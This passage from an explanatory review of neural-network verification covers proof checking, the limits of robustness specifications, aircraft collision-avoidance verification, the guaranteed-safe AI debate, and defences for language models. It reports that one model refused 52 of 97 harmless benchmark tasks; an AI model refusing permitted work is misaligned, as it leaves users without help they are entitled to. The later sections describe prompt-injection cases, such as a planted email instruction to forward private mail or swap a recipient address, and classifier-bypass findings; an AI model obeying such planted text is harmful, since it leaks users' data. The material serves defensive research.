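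Marabou, Reluplex's successor, can produce such proof trees, but their size is the main obstacle. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that proof size depends heavily on the number of splits, and that recording a whole proof may take a lot of memory even for small networks. A complete proof would have to cover every branch, and β-CROWN needed over 200,000 branches per property on one small CIFAR-10 network. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) shortens Marabou's proofs by removing intermediate results that the final contradiction does not use. NeuralSAT's developers have also published work on generating and checking proofs. The competition does not yet require proofs, and its organisers describe requiring them as a longer-term goal.

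Solvers for logic puzzles are further ahead because they have fast, formally verified checkers. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write verified checkers for three families of logic solvers, and used these checkers to find soundness defects in five solvers and three existing proof checkers. One of the solvers produced valid proofs of a different problem from the one it had been given. A checker for neural networks therefore has to read the original network and specification rather than rely on the verifier's translation.

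Another option is to prove the verifier's own code correct. In *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine*, Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026) proved that the part of the verifier VERAPAK that divides a problem into pieces always finishes and that its structure is correct. The proof does not cover the interchangeable components that attack or verify each piece.

The most trusted tools are proof assistants such as Lean and Isabelle, which check every step of an argument with a small core program. Daggitt (2026) warns that writing a network into a proof assistant may crash it, since even networks considered small can have tens of millions of parameters. The practical approach for networks of that size is to run the fast verifier outside the proof assistant and check its output. A checked proof still covers only the network as a mathematical function, so rounding errors in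 the installed software have to be bounded separately.

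## What a proved property leaves out

A correct proof can still prove too little. An engineer can fully specify a sorting program by requiring that, for every possible input, the output contain the same items in ascending order. Nobody has a comparable specification for a program that uses images of a street to report whether a pedestrian is crossing.

### Writing down "pedestrian"

In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) asked what the specification should be for the part of an autonomous car that distinguishes humans from other objects. That specification would have to be a condition on pixel values that holds for every picture of a pedestrian and for no other picture. Anyone who could write that condition could run it on the camera's output and would not need the neural network.

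Researchers therefore prove a stand-in, usually that every allowed variant of one picture gets the label that people gave the original. The stand-in relies on that one human label of "pedestrian" and assumes it also applies to pictures that differ slightly from the original. Stand-ins for other tasks also leave things out. In one competition benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe, an object detector passes if at least one of its predicted boxes still reports the same object with enough confidence, even if the detector also reports several objects that aren't there.

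### Attacks that ignore the pixel limit

Few real attackers have to limit how much they change each pixel. Someone who wants a car to misread a stop sign can put stickers on the sign and has no reason to make them faint. A sticker that fills 1% of a 224-by-224 picture covers about 500 pixels, or 1,500 colour values. If each value moves by half its range, the largest change is sixteen times the usual limit of 8/255. The ℓ2 length of the whole change is about 19, while the largest radius in the smoothing results for ImageNet is 3.

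Ordinary changes in the light can exceed the limit as well. A shadow that darkens a picture by a tenth turns a pixel value of 200 into 180, a change of 20 when the limit is eight. The network may well still give the right answer, but the proof does not cover this case.

A verifier can handle other kinds of change if someone can express them mathematically. One technique is to put a generator network in front of the classifier to produce the changed pictures, and then verify the two as one network. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark in which the generator slants handwritten digits, so the verifier varies the generator's inputs instead of the pixels. In another, a generator draws the view from a car behind another vehicle. Its inputs are the distance to that vehicle and four numbers that control the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the picture, and the property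 is that this estimate must be close to the distance given to the generator.

That is much closer to what a driver cares about than a limit on pixel changes. But the proof covers only the images the generator can produce, and the generator learned to produce them from examples. The proof doesn't cover a wet road at dusk if the generator can't produce an image of one.

### A hundredth of a millimetre

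The MetaRoom benchmark replaces the pixel limit with a physical movement. It uses dense three-dimensional maps of indoor scenes to calculate what a robot's camera would see from a slightly different position. The classifier receives a picture of 32 by 56 pixels and chooses among 20 labels. The camera either moves along one axis or turns about another. The specification gives each pixel's lowest and highest values during the movement. The verifier must prove that every picture within those bounds gets the same label as the picture from the starting position.

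The movements are tiny, and Ladner and colleagues give 0.00001 metres and 0.00025 degrees as examples. A robot travelling at one metre per second covers 0.00001 metres in ten microseconds. If its camera takes 30 pictures a second, the robot moves 33 millimetres between pictures, about 3,300 times as far. Each proof covers 0.02 millimetres, counting both directions, so one metre of travel past one object would take 50,000 proofs, all of which would assume that the furniture had not moved since the scan.

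A weaker guarantee can cover larger camera movements. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) evaluates robot controllers with camera offsets of up to a millimetre and a degree, varying all six position and angle coordinates at once. These limits are a hundred times MetaRoom's for distance and 4,000 times for angle. But the guarantee is probabilistic, and the evaluation draws the offsets at random instead of letting an attacker choose them.

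### Pictures nobody tested, and answers that are stable but wrong

Even a complete set of proofs for a test collection covers only a tiny fraction of possible pictures. With a perturbation limit of 8/255, the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10 and their allowed variants make up at most 10³⁷⁸⁴ of about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible pictures. Nearly all the others are noise, but they include almost every photograph a user will submit.

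To predict performance on new pictures, an assessor has to use statistics. Suppose a network has a certified accuracy of 66% on 10,000 test pictures. If the pictures it processes in use come from the same source, the figure should hold to within about one percentage point. No proof shows that they will come from the same source. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of drivers who become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to them. A safety record from before that change could no longer predict the accident rate.

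A Lipschitz network can compute a guarantee for each new picture it receives. But the new picture has no label to check the answer against, so the guarantee shows only that the answer is stable. The network may classify a pedestrian as a lamp post, with a valid guarantee that no small change to the picture would change that answer.

Stability and correctness can also conflict. At the limit of 0.3 that Mądry and colleagues used for digits, an attacker can add a visible grey bar to the top of a handwritten 1, and some readers would then see a 7. A network with a guarantee at that limit must still label the picture a 1. In general, if two pictures with different true labels lie within ε of each other, a classifier that labels both correctly cannot have a guarantee at ε for either. Bartoldson and colleagues' 727 invalid pictures suggest that such conflicts already occur at 8/255.

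A smaller ε would avoid most of these conflicts but would also leave more attacks outside the guarantee. The right ε differs from picture to picture, because a distant pedestrian a few pixels tall disappears after a much smaller change than one who fills the frame. A requirement with one ε for all pictures is therefore too strict for some and too lax for others.

### Aircraft collision avoidance, the favourable case

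Specifications are easier to write when each input is already a physical quantity. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, tells the aircraft when to turn. Its developers calculated the advice for each situation and stored it in a very large table. Researchers then proposed replacing the table with neural networks about a thousandth of its size, and these networks became a standard test for verifiers.

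The system uses 45 neural networks, each with 300 neurons. It chooses a network according to its previous advice (five possibilities) and the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude (nine possibilities). The chosen network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It then scores five options: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, and "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed. The system advises the option with the lowest score.

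Katz and colleagues' study of these networks lists ten written properties. In plain words, one of them is that if the other aircraft is straight ahead and flying towards this one, the system must order a turn. In the formula, "straight ahead" becomes a range of angles, "towards" becomes a range of headings, and "must order a turn" means that "clear of conflict" may not have the lowest score. The property covers a continuous range of encounters rather than just the inputs near a test case, it needs no human labels, and current verifiers can prove or disprove it.

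But each property concerns a single piece of advice. The system gives new advice every second, and each turn changes the situation for the next piece of advice. A network could satisfy the property about oncoming aircraft and still advise a series of turns that ends in a collision. To rule that out, a proof has to include the motion of both aircraft. Engineers call this kind of proof closed-loop verification.

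Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, attempted this with assumptions that favoured the system. They assumed that the sensors were perfect, that the aircraft followed the advice immediately, and that the other aircraft flew straight at constant speed. They defined a collision as coming within 500 feet horizontally at the same altitude.

Their method works backwards from the collisions:

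1. Round the positions, speeds and headings to a grid, so that the networks only ever receive a finite number of different inputs.
2. Divide all possible collisions into small groups, 1,267,200 of them on the first grid.
3. For each group, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, and run the networks on those grid points to see whether they would have given the advice that leads to the collision.
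4. Repeat until no earlier position is left, which proves that group impossible, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system starts to operate. In the second case, the program has found a complete path to a collision.

The search usually found a collision in less than a minute. Rounding alone might have caused these collisions, so Bak and Tran replayed such cases on the original networks without rounding, and the aircraft still collided. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the other's path when the system turned it back. In another, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the other aircraft passed from −180 to +180 degrees. Those two numbers describe the same direction but are at opposite ends of the network's input range.

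Random testing would have missed some of these cases. Bak and Tran ran 150 million simulated encounters with both aircraft at the same altitude, and about one in 88,000 ended in a collision. The system's own aircraft was flying no faster than 452 feet per second in any of those collisions, but the backward search found a collision at 882.

They did prove that, under their assumptions, no collision is possible in a narrower range, when the system's own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took about 32 minutes and 3.7 million cases. It applies to the version that rounds its inputs, so it would cover a maker's product only if the product included the rounding step. Just below that range, at 964 feet per second, they found a collision when using the original networks.

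These networks were an early prototype, and the results don't show that any aircraft in service is unsafe. But they do show that an assessor can't combine proofs about a component into a proof about the system. A system-level proof also depends on how the other aircraft behaves. If that aircraft is faster and its pilot is trying to collide, no advice can guarantee an escape, so any proof of safety has to assume there is no such pilot.

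### Proofs relative to a model of the world

Seshia and colleagues drew a similar conclusion about cars. They propose leaving "pedestrian" undefined and specifying the behaviour of the whole vehicle, for example that it keeps a minimum distance from any object while moving. That property is easy to write down, but proving it raises the difficulty with recognition again. A car can only keep its distance from objects that its sensors detect, so someone still has to state how often the detector may miss one.

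The proof also needs a description of the surroundings. Seshia and colleagues say it may be impossible even to list all the relevant variables in rush-hour traffic. An engineer could allow for every conceivable behaviour of other drivers, but the verifier would then report many accidents that could never happen. They suggest looking for assumptions that are sufficient for the proof and that the car can check as it drives. If an assumption fails, the car can then detect that the guarantee no longer applies.

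Dalrymple and colleagues extended this idea to advanced AI in general. A "guaranteed safe" system, as they define it, has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, relative to the model.

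"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models by how much safety each would provide. The lowest level has no explicit model. Higher levels use, in ascending order, simulators that nobody can inspect, cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited, and models proved to follow from the laws of physics. People are too complicated to predict, so a model can list a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the safety proof must hold for all of them.

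A footnote shows how errors in the model weaken the guarantee. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand and one step per second, this lower bound falls to 37% after 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. Keeping it at 99.9% over the same period would require an error rate of about one in a million.

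### Can anyone build the model?

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that nobody will soon have models of the physical world that are good enough for the threats that matter most. Engineers used a formal verification tool to prove that certain faults could not occur in the software that landed the Perseverance Mars rover in 2021, but the proof did not cover the parachute, the weather or a defective transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only a fifth of the risk to software.

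Biology is harder still. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating the virus and a human body over years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even with a perfect model, someone would have to measure the body's starting state. Dickson also asks how a buyer could know that a machine matches the one described in the proof and has no hidden defects or back doors.

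Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, answers in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model need not be exact as long as it is sound. "The temperature stays below 50 degrees" can be true and useful without predicting the exact temperature. To show that a virus cannot infect people, it would be enough to check each of its proteins against the proteins on the surface of human cells and reject any virus that might get in. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, but Ammann accepts that loss for the sake of caution. Hatfield-Dodds had already said in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that such proposals would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

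Steve Omohundro, another co-author, would avoid predicting biological effects. He suggests, in a comment on Ammann's reply, that a safety board should list the permitted DNA sequences and that a synthesis machine should provably refuse all others. That property is precise enough to prove, but the board must still judge whether the listed sequences are harmless.

Dickson also says the advocates expect failure rates of 0%. Martinez Suñe objects that the proposal requires a quantified risk, not zero risk. Ammann mentions proofs that a probability stays below 1%, and adds a monitor that switches to a simple backup controller when events depart from the model. Hatfield-Dodds thinks such a monitor is an excellent idea but would be pointless if the guarantee were real. That objection goes too far, because a guarantee that depends on assumptions is more useful when something checks them.

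Soundness is harder to achieve than the temperature example suggests. A model has to allow for everything that might happen, but if it allows for too much, the safety property becomes false, as it does when the other pilot may be trying to collide. Even for pure software, it can be hard to decide what the model should include. In the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, one commenter asks how anyone would prove that a program never triggers an unknown bug in another database server through a series of ordinary requests. The specification would have to describe every other system the program might affect.

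Dalrymple and colleagues make two broader replies. The first is that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably must be able to predict the world, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This is weaker than it looks, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a proof has to cover every course of events. The second, better reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a written model at least lets other people inspect them.

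The two sides are closer on particular applications than their general claims suggest. Dickson expects formal verification to keep making cars and drones safer. Ammann considers the approach unsuitable for chatbots, because natural language is too open, and wants guarantees about a modelled use, such as managing an electrical grid, rather than about large AI models themselves. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains when asked whether the method is feasible, but the dangers of general AI when asked why it matters. The complaint is fair on the evidence so far, since nothing in the replies shows how to write a specification for a system that deals freely with people.

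### What the work of 2025 and 2026 has delivered

In the comments on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds called the proposal "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. The largest attempt to provide one is a £59 million programme at ARIA, the United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Dalrymple led it first, and Ammann has since taken over. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees.

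The programme has since moved towards software. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved so fast that the programme no longer needed to train specialised ones. Instead, £18 million went to tools for modelling and proof. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency also dropped a planned funding call for systems that control physical processes, and is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove production software and hardware secure. Earlier projects on physical applications continue to their scheduled end. In one, a team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes.

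ARIA attributes the change to the pace of AI and the urgency of cybersecurity, not to any failure to model the physical world. Still, the critics had least to object to in the new focus area, where engineers had already shown that the method works. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's plan of May 2026, Ammann cites an earlier American project whose verified components withstood sustained attacks by test teams, including on a manned helicopter. The plan leaves energy, transport and medical devices for later, as the tools mature, and the programme ends in 2027.

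The dispute over physical systems remains open. Dickson accepted that AI would help find proofs but doubted that it would help much with models and specifications. AI has since improved at finding proofs so quickly that ARIA is now designing its tools for large numbers of AI agents. As these agents take over proof-finding, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and their assumptions, which people will still have to read and judge.

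## Language models and agents

Writing a specification is even harder for a language model, a network that extends a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers also want these models to resist deliberate manipulation, but nearly every term in the definition of an adversarial example has to change to apply to them.

### What changes when the input is text

An evaluator can cap how much an attacker changes an image, for example at 8/255 per pixel value, but text has no natural equivalent of this limit. Adding "not" to a sentence reverses it, while a good paraphrase can change every word and preserve the meaning. Text is also discrete, so an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount, and open-ended, so they can write anything at any length. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, according to *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026).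 That allows about 10⁹⁴ different 20-token texts.

An image classifier's output can be checked against a correct label, but a question to a language model has many acceptable answers. The developer's written policy defines which answers are forbidden, and an adversarial example is an input that gets the model to produce one of them. In large tests, testers usually use another language model to judge whether an answer is forbidden.

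In a jailbreak, the user attacks the model to get a forbidden answer. In a prompt injection, an outsider attacks the user by hiding an instruction in an email, web page or document that the model reads during the user's task. The model receives the task and the document as one stream of text, so it cannot reliably tell which instructions have authority, and it may obey the hidden one as if it came from the user. Prompt injection mainly threatens agents, which are language models with tools such as an email account or a web browser. Unlike an image classifier, which only outputs a label, a deceived agent can take harmful actions such as sending private data to a stranger.

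### Training the model to refuse

Developers train models to refuse forbidden requests and add known attacks, paired with the right responses, to the training data, much as in adversarial training for images. To defend against prompt injection, some developers train the model to give text from documents less authority than the user's instructions, as *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes. The worst case could be any possible text, but training covers only the attacks that people or programs have come up with.

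Newer models resist familiar attacks better. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on MultiAgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary office, banking and travel tasks and a set of planted instructions. Each model faced 949 attacked cases with no other protection. The attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time on GPT-4.1 and 24.6% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 1.5% on Claude Fable 5 and never on GPT-5.5. The small Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite also had a low rate, 2.1%, perhaps because it was not capable enough to carry out the attacker's tasks. It completed only 28% of the ordinary ones. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's zero may reflect the benchmark's use of fixed attacks, since adaptive attacks in a large public competition had some success against every leading model tested. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) cites a 2025 result in which adaptive attacks bypassed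 twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections.

Caution also makes models less useful. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, possibly because it recognised a benchmark about attacks. That count presumably includes runs with extra protection, because the model completed 69% of the tasks without it. *The Same Zero* (2026) compares two simple defences on AgentDojo, the benchmark on which MultiAgentDojo is based. A filter that restricts the agent's tools reduced attack success to 0%, but the agent then completed only 25% of its tasks. With stronger wording in the model's instructions, 1.9% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 87.7% of its tasks.

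### Classifiers that watch the conversation

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and put separate classifiers around it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a system in which one classifier reads the user's input, and another reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop the answer partway. Both learn from artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written description of permitted and forbidden content. If a new threat appears, the developer can change the constitution and generate new examples.

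*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 system refused 0.38% of production traffic and added 23% to the computation. Further testing also found attacks that worked because each classifier checked only half of the conversation. Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier" that checks each answer together with the question. It was more robust but needed 50% more computation, so they put checks that use less computation in front of it.

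In the final version, the first check is a linear probe. The protected model computes many internal values, ψ, for every token anyway, and the probe combines them into a score:

score = w·ψ + b,

where w and b are learned. The system averages the score over recent tokens so that one odd token doesn't stop a harmless answer. On a model with 27 billion parameters, such a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, against 8 billion for a small separate classifier. If the average passes a threshold, a second classifier reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. About 5.5% of traffic went to this second stage.

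To test each version, Anthropic paid people to look for a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions about weapons. An attack counted as "high-risk" if it worked on more than five of the questions. A language model graded the answers, and an answer counted as a success if it met at least half as many criteria as one from an unprotected model.

| System | Computation, relative to first row | High-risk attacks found | Production traffic refused |
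|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

If the classifiers in the first row add 23% to computation, as the 2025 system did, the final version adds less than 1%. The false refusal rate is also low. When Anthropic ran the final version alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, it flagged one query in 2,000, and some of those flags were presumably correct.

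The evidence for greater robustness is weaker. If the final version were no better than the first, testers would have found 3.7 high-risk attacks on average in 198,000 queries, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. No tester found an attack on the final version that worked on all eight questions, but experts outside the paid programme found such attacks on the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

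Cunningham and colleagues also ran the probe on about 7,000 exchanges recorded in earlier tests. With the probe alone, set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. The set of attacks was fixed, so this figure has the same weakness as AutoAttack's scores for images.

Layers help most when they miss different attacks. If one layer misses 2% of attacks and another misses 10%, and their errors are independent, only 0.2% get past both. The probe and the separate classifier did make less similar errors than two separate classifiers did. But multiplying the miss rates underestimates how many attacks succeed, because an attacker can keep whatever passes the first layer and adapt it to get past the second. Each layer is also a learned model with its own adversarial examples, and NIST argues that no fixed set of guardrails is enough.

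### Proofs for limited changes to a text

A defence can be proved to work if the attacker may make only a few changes. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2024) proposed a method called erase-and-check. Suppose a filter recognises a harmful request P, and an attacker adds up to d tokens to the end to get it past the filter. Erase-and-check runs the filter on the full text, then on the text without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to d. One of these versions is exactly P, so the filter recognises it and the whole text is rejected. This argument works for any filter, however it was trained.

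But the filter has to recognise P itself, and the proof does not cover a paraphrase of P. The program runs the filter d + 1 times, or 21 times when d = 20, and each run could raise a false alarm on a harmless text. If the attacker may instead insert three tokens anywhere, and the resulting text has 100 tokens, the program has to try every way of removing up to three, which takes 166,751 runs. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) cites the method as evidence that certified defences scale poorly.

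Randomised smoothing also has a version for words. For a text of 100 words, a program can repeatedly keep ten words at random, have a classifier label what is left, and take a vote. If an attacker replaces three words, a random selection avoids all three with probability

(90 × 89 × 88)/(100 × 99 × 98) ≈ 0.73.

An attacker who replaces any three words can therefore change at most about 27% of the votes. With two classes, a label that has 78% of the votes still wins. This guarantee might suit a spam filter whose attackers make small edits. It does little against a jailbreak, because the attacker can write the whole text from scratch.

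### Bounds for transformers

Nearly all language models are transformers, whose attention layers combine information from different tokens. To apply bound propagation to them, a verifier needs a continuous perturbation set, which it can build from embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model first converts its tokens. For each word in a sentence, Ladner and Althoff form the smallest convex region that contains the embeddings of its synonyms. With five choices for each of ten words, the resulting set contains nearly ten million sentences, and a bound that holds on the whole set applies to all of them. The set also contains points that correspond to no word, so a proof can fail even if every real sentence is safe.

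*NLP Verification* (2024) reviews verifiers that pass intervals or zonotopes through networks that process text. One of them, DeepT, was designed to prove that replacing words with synonyms does not change a transformer's answer. It can handle much larger networks than an earlier transformer verifier, but the multiplications in attention layers loosen the bounds on the network's output. The small vision transformers in the 2026 verification competition had only two or three layers, and their designers had replaced one standard operation with a simpler one.

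*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* applies a zonotope method to the whole of GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to check whether the predicted next token stays the same when the embeddings change by up to 0.002. The method succeeded on 40% of 50 texts. It is not sound, because it estimates part of the bound from samples and multiplies the estimate by a safety factor. A safety factor of 1.5 raised the success rate to 54%, but some results at that setting were unsound. With a factor of 2, none of the 450 checks on GPT-2 and a smaller model gave an unsound result.

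Ladner and Althoff write that verifiers do not yet scale to a full language model. They propose verifying each block of layers separately and showing that the outputs of one block always fall within the set of inputs checked for the next. At one layer of GPT-2, the set they could handle was still about five times too small. Even a better verifier could not prove GPT-2 stable, because replacing a single word with a synonym changed its next token in 21% of cases.

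The competition's safeNLP benchmark avoids the problem by verifying only a small part of the system. Its two safety tasks are to detect when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine and when a user asks for medical advice. An existing language model, Sentence-BERT, turns each sentence into numbers. The tools verify a network that takes 30 of these numbers, passes them through 128 hidden neurons and chooses between two classes. This network has 4,226 parameters.

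Ladner and colleagues describe how the benchmark's designers altered each relevant sentence by changing characters or words, or by having another language model rephrase it. The designers then drew the smallest box around the resulting embeddings. The verifier must prove that every point in the box gets the right class. The proof does not cover Sentence-BERT, which produces the embeddings. If Sentence-BERT maps a new paraphrase to a point outside the box, the guarantee does not apply to that sentence. The box may also contain embeddings of sentences that mean something else. A chatbot certificate based on such a proof would have to state that it covers the small classifier and not the chatbot.

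### Security by design

The most useful proofs about agents establish limits on what the language model's output can do, however the model behaves. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, splits the agent's work between two models. A planning model sees only the user's request and a description of the tools, and writes a short program that an ordinary interpreter runs. A quarantined model reads emails and web pages, but it has no tools and can only return data.

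Suppose Alice asks her agent to send Bob a summary of today's email from Carol. The planning model writes:

1. message = today's email from Carol
2. summary = the quarantined model's summary of the message
3. send the summary to Bob

Suppose the email contains a planted instruction to forward Alice's other mail to a stranger. The instruction never reaches the planning model. The quarantined model may follow it, but it can only return text as the "summary", which the next step sends to Bob. No wording of the email can add a fourth step. This follows from how the interpreter works, whatever the quarantined model outputs, so nobody has to calculate a bound on a neural network.

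The email can still make the summary false. The harm can be greater if the task takes a recipient's address from the email. If Alice asks the agent to send a confidential report to the address in Carol's email, an attacker who altered the email could insert their own address without changing the program's steps. CaMeL's interpreter therefore also records where each value came from and who may read it. A policy can restrict the report to Alice and Bob, and the interpreter checks this before sending. This blocks the attacker's address, but it would also block a genuine new address for a colleague whom Alice forgot to list.

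These policies are hard to write well. *The Same Zero* describes a check that looked for a field called "recipient", but the email tool used "recipients", "cc" and "bcc", so the check missed every address. Another policy allowed payments only to known accounts and blocked a legitimate payment to a new landlord.

The interpreter can also contain mistakes. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that CaMeL's interpreter misses some indirect influences, as Peters-Gill and colleagues explain. For example, suppose a program sets x to 0 and changes it to 1 only if an email contains a certain word. If the word is missing, the interpreter still labels x as trusted data, even though x's value depends on the email.

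### What the protection costs

A CaMeL agent has to commit to its plan before it sees any data, so unlike an ordinary agent, it can't add a step if an email turns out to require one. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL reduced task success by 21.6 percentage points on average over five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Better planning models may reduce the loss further.

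Those tests ran with the data policies switched off, so they show only what is lost by fixing the steps in advance. When Garby and colleagues tested CaMeL with policies on, it completed 18 of 48 AgentDojo tasks. Their own design, which also enforces data policies, completed roughly twice as many, about the same as CaMeL without policies. In *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents another competing system, an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, against 59 for SecureClaw. Both results deserve some caution because they come from rival designers, and adapting CaMeL for the SecureClaw tests may have hurt its performance. Still, a buyer should expect an agent with these protections to complete noticeably fewer tasks.

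Protecting each agent separately is not enough when agents work together. On MultiAgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases on average without CaMeL and in 0.2% when each agent used it. In every remaining success, one agent included text from an untrusted source in its request to a second agent, which treated the whole request as a trusted instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave agents a separate channel for data and made the interpreter keep untrusted text out of the instructions. No attack then succeeded, but the success rate on the maintenance tasks fell by a further 3.2 points.

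### A machine-checked proof about an agent

Dongol used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to prove security properties of agents. In one example, Alice's agent looks up her private account number, reads an email and shows her a summary. The agent also has a tool for fetching web pages, and a planted instruction could make it pass on the number through that tool. An ordinary program, the monitor, stands between the model and its tools. If the monitor withdraws the web tool when the agent reads the email, any later attempt by the model to use it has no effect.

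Dongol's "fence theorem" generalises this. The monitor must permanently withdraw every tool that an injected instruction could call, no later than the first untrusted read. An injection then can't help the attacker distinguish any two secrets that they couldn't already distinguish with some input to the same agent running a model that never obeys planted instructions. This holds even if the attacker chooses which texts the model obeys and when, as long as the timing is fixed in advance and each instruction triggers a single tool call. If the monitor withdraws a tool any later, an injected call can run first.

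The definition compares an agent with an obedient one because a stricter rule would forbid useful work. For example, a calendar assistant that answers meeting requests has to reveal when Alice is free. But the comparison can also permit too much. If the normal task is to tell an outsider whether their guess at a secret number is right, then for any two numbers, some guess gets different answers. An agent that reveals the number outright because of an injection therefore also meets the definition.

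The theorem covers leaks, not other harm such as deleting files. It also requires a plan fixed in advance, which excludes agents whose model chooses each step during the task. An agent that has to reply to an email after reading it can't use a fence that withdraws its email tool. A monitor that blocked everything would pass the security test, so an assessor also has to check that the agent completes its tasks. The proof also assumes that every tool call goes through the monitor, that outsiders can't write to trusted sources, and that a new session retains nothing from untrusted texts read in an earlier one. A shared calendar that accepts strangers' invitations breaks the second assumption, and an agent with long-term memory can break the third. An assessor would have to check these assumptions on the installed system.

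## What standards bodies have written about robustness and proof

To rely on a proof like Dongol's, an assessor would need a standard that names the property to prove and the assumptions to check. None of the documents below does this for a whole AI system. The closest is an ISO/IEC standard from 2023, which explains how to prove particular properties of a neural network. NIST treats proof as one of three promising defences against adversarial examples, and the current European draft on AI security relies on testing and documentation.

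### Statistical, formal and empirical methods

ISO/IEC's 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, published in March 2021, is a technical report, which describes existing methods and sets no requirements. In it, ISO/IEC sort the ways of assessing robustness into three groups:

- *Statistical methods* calculate performance measures from data, both for classifiers and for networks that estimate a number.
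- *Formal methods* prove something about the network. One goal is to find the "maximum stable space", the largest region around an input in which the answer stays the same. The techniques include solvers and abstract interpretation, the family to which interval bounds and zonotopes belong.
- *Empirical methods* include field trials, testing after the fact and benchmarks.

Certified accuracy combines formal and statistical methods, because a verifier tries to prove that the model is robust on each picture and the evaluator counts the successes. Robust accuracy under PGD is purely statistical. No heading in Part 1 mentions adversarial attacks, although an annex covers ways of perturbing data, and nothing in the outline corresponds to the advice of Tramèr and colleagues on adaptive attacks. CEN approved the text unchanged as a European technical report in December 2023.

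### ISO/IEC's method for proving robustness

Part 2, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), is the closest thing to a standard for verified networks. It is a full international standard, so it contains requirements, marked by the word "shall", as well as recommendations. It covers how to select, apply and manage formal methods to prove robustness properties. The developer builds a mathematical model of everything the network can do, states a requirement mathematically, and runs a formal method to check whether the network meets it.

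Before stating a requirement, the developer has to define a domain, the set of inputs the network is supposed to handle. Clearly defined attributes must determine which inputs belong to it. ISO/IEC made this mandatory only in the published text; the 2022 draft said only that a domain needs such attributes to be of practical use. For a face detector, the attributes might be that a face measures at least 40 by 40 pixels and that more than 70% of it is visible. For a system that reads text, one attribute might be the maximum sentence length.

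A buyer can use a face domain of this kind to decide when to trust the product, but a verifier can't use it directly, because a visible face is as hard to specify in pixel values as a pedestrian. ISO/IEC propose verifying "relevant proxy specifications" within the domain, which are much like the stand-in properties that researchers prove. In one of their examples, every picture made by rotating a correctly classified photograph of a car by up to five degrees must still get the label "car". ISO/IEC acknowledge that such a local property covers only the picture it starts from, not the rest of the test set. They suggest global properties, which cover every possible input, for systems whose inputs have a meaning of their own, such as aircraft collision avoidance.

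The standard names four kinds of property:

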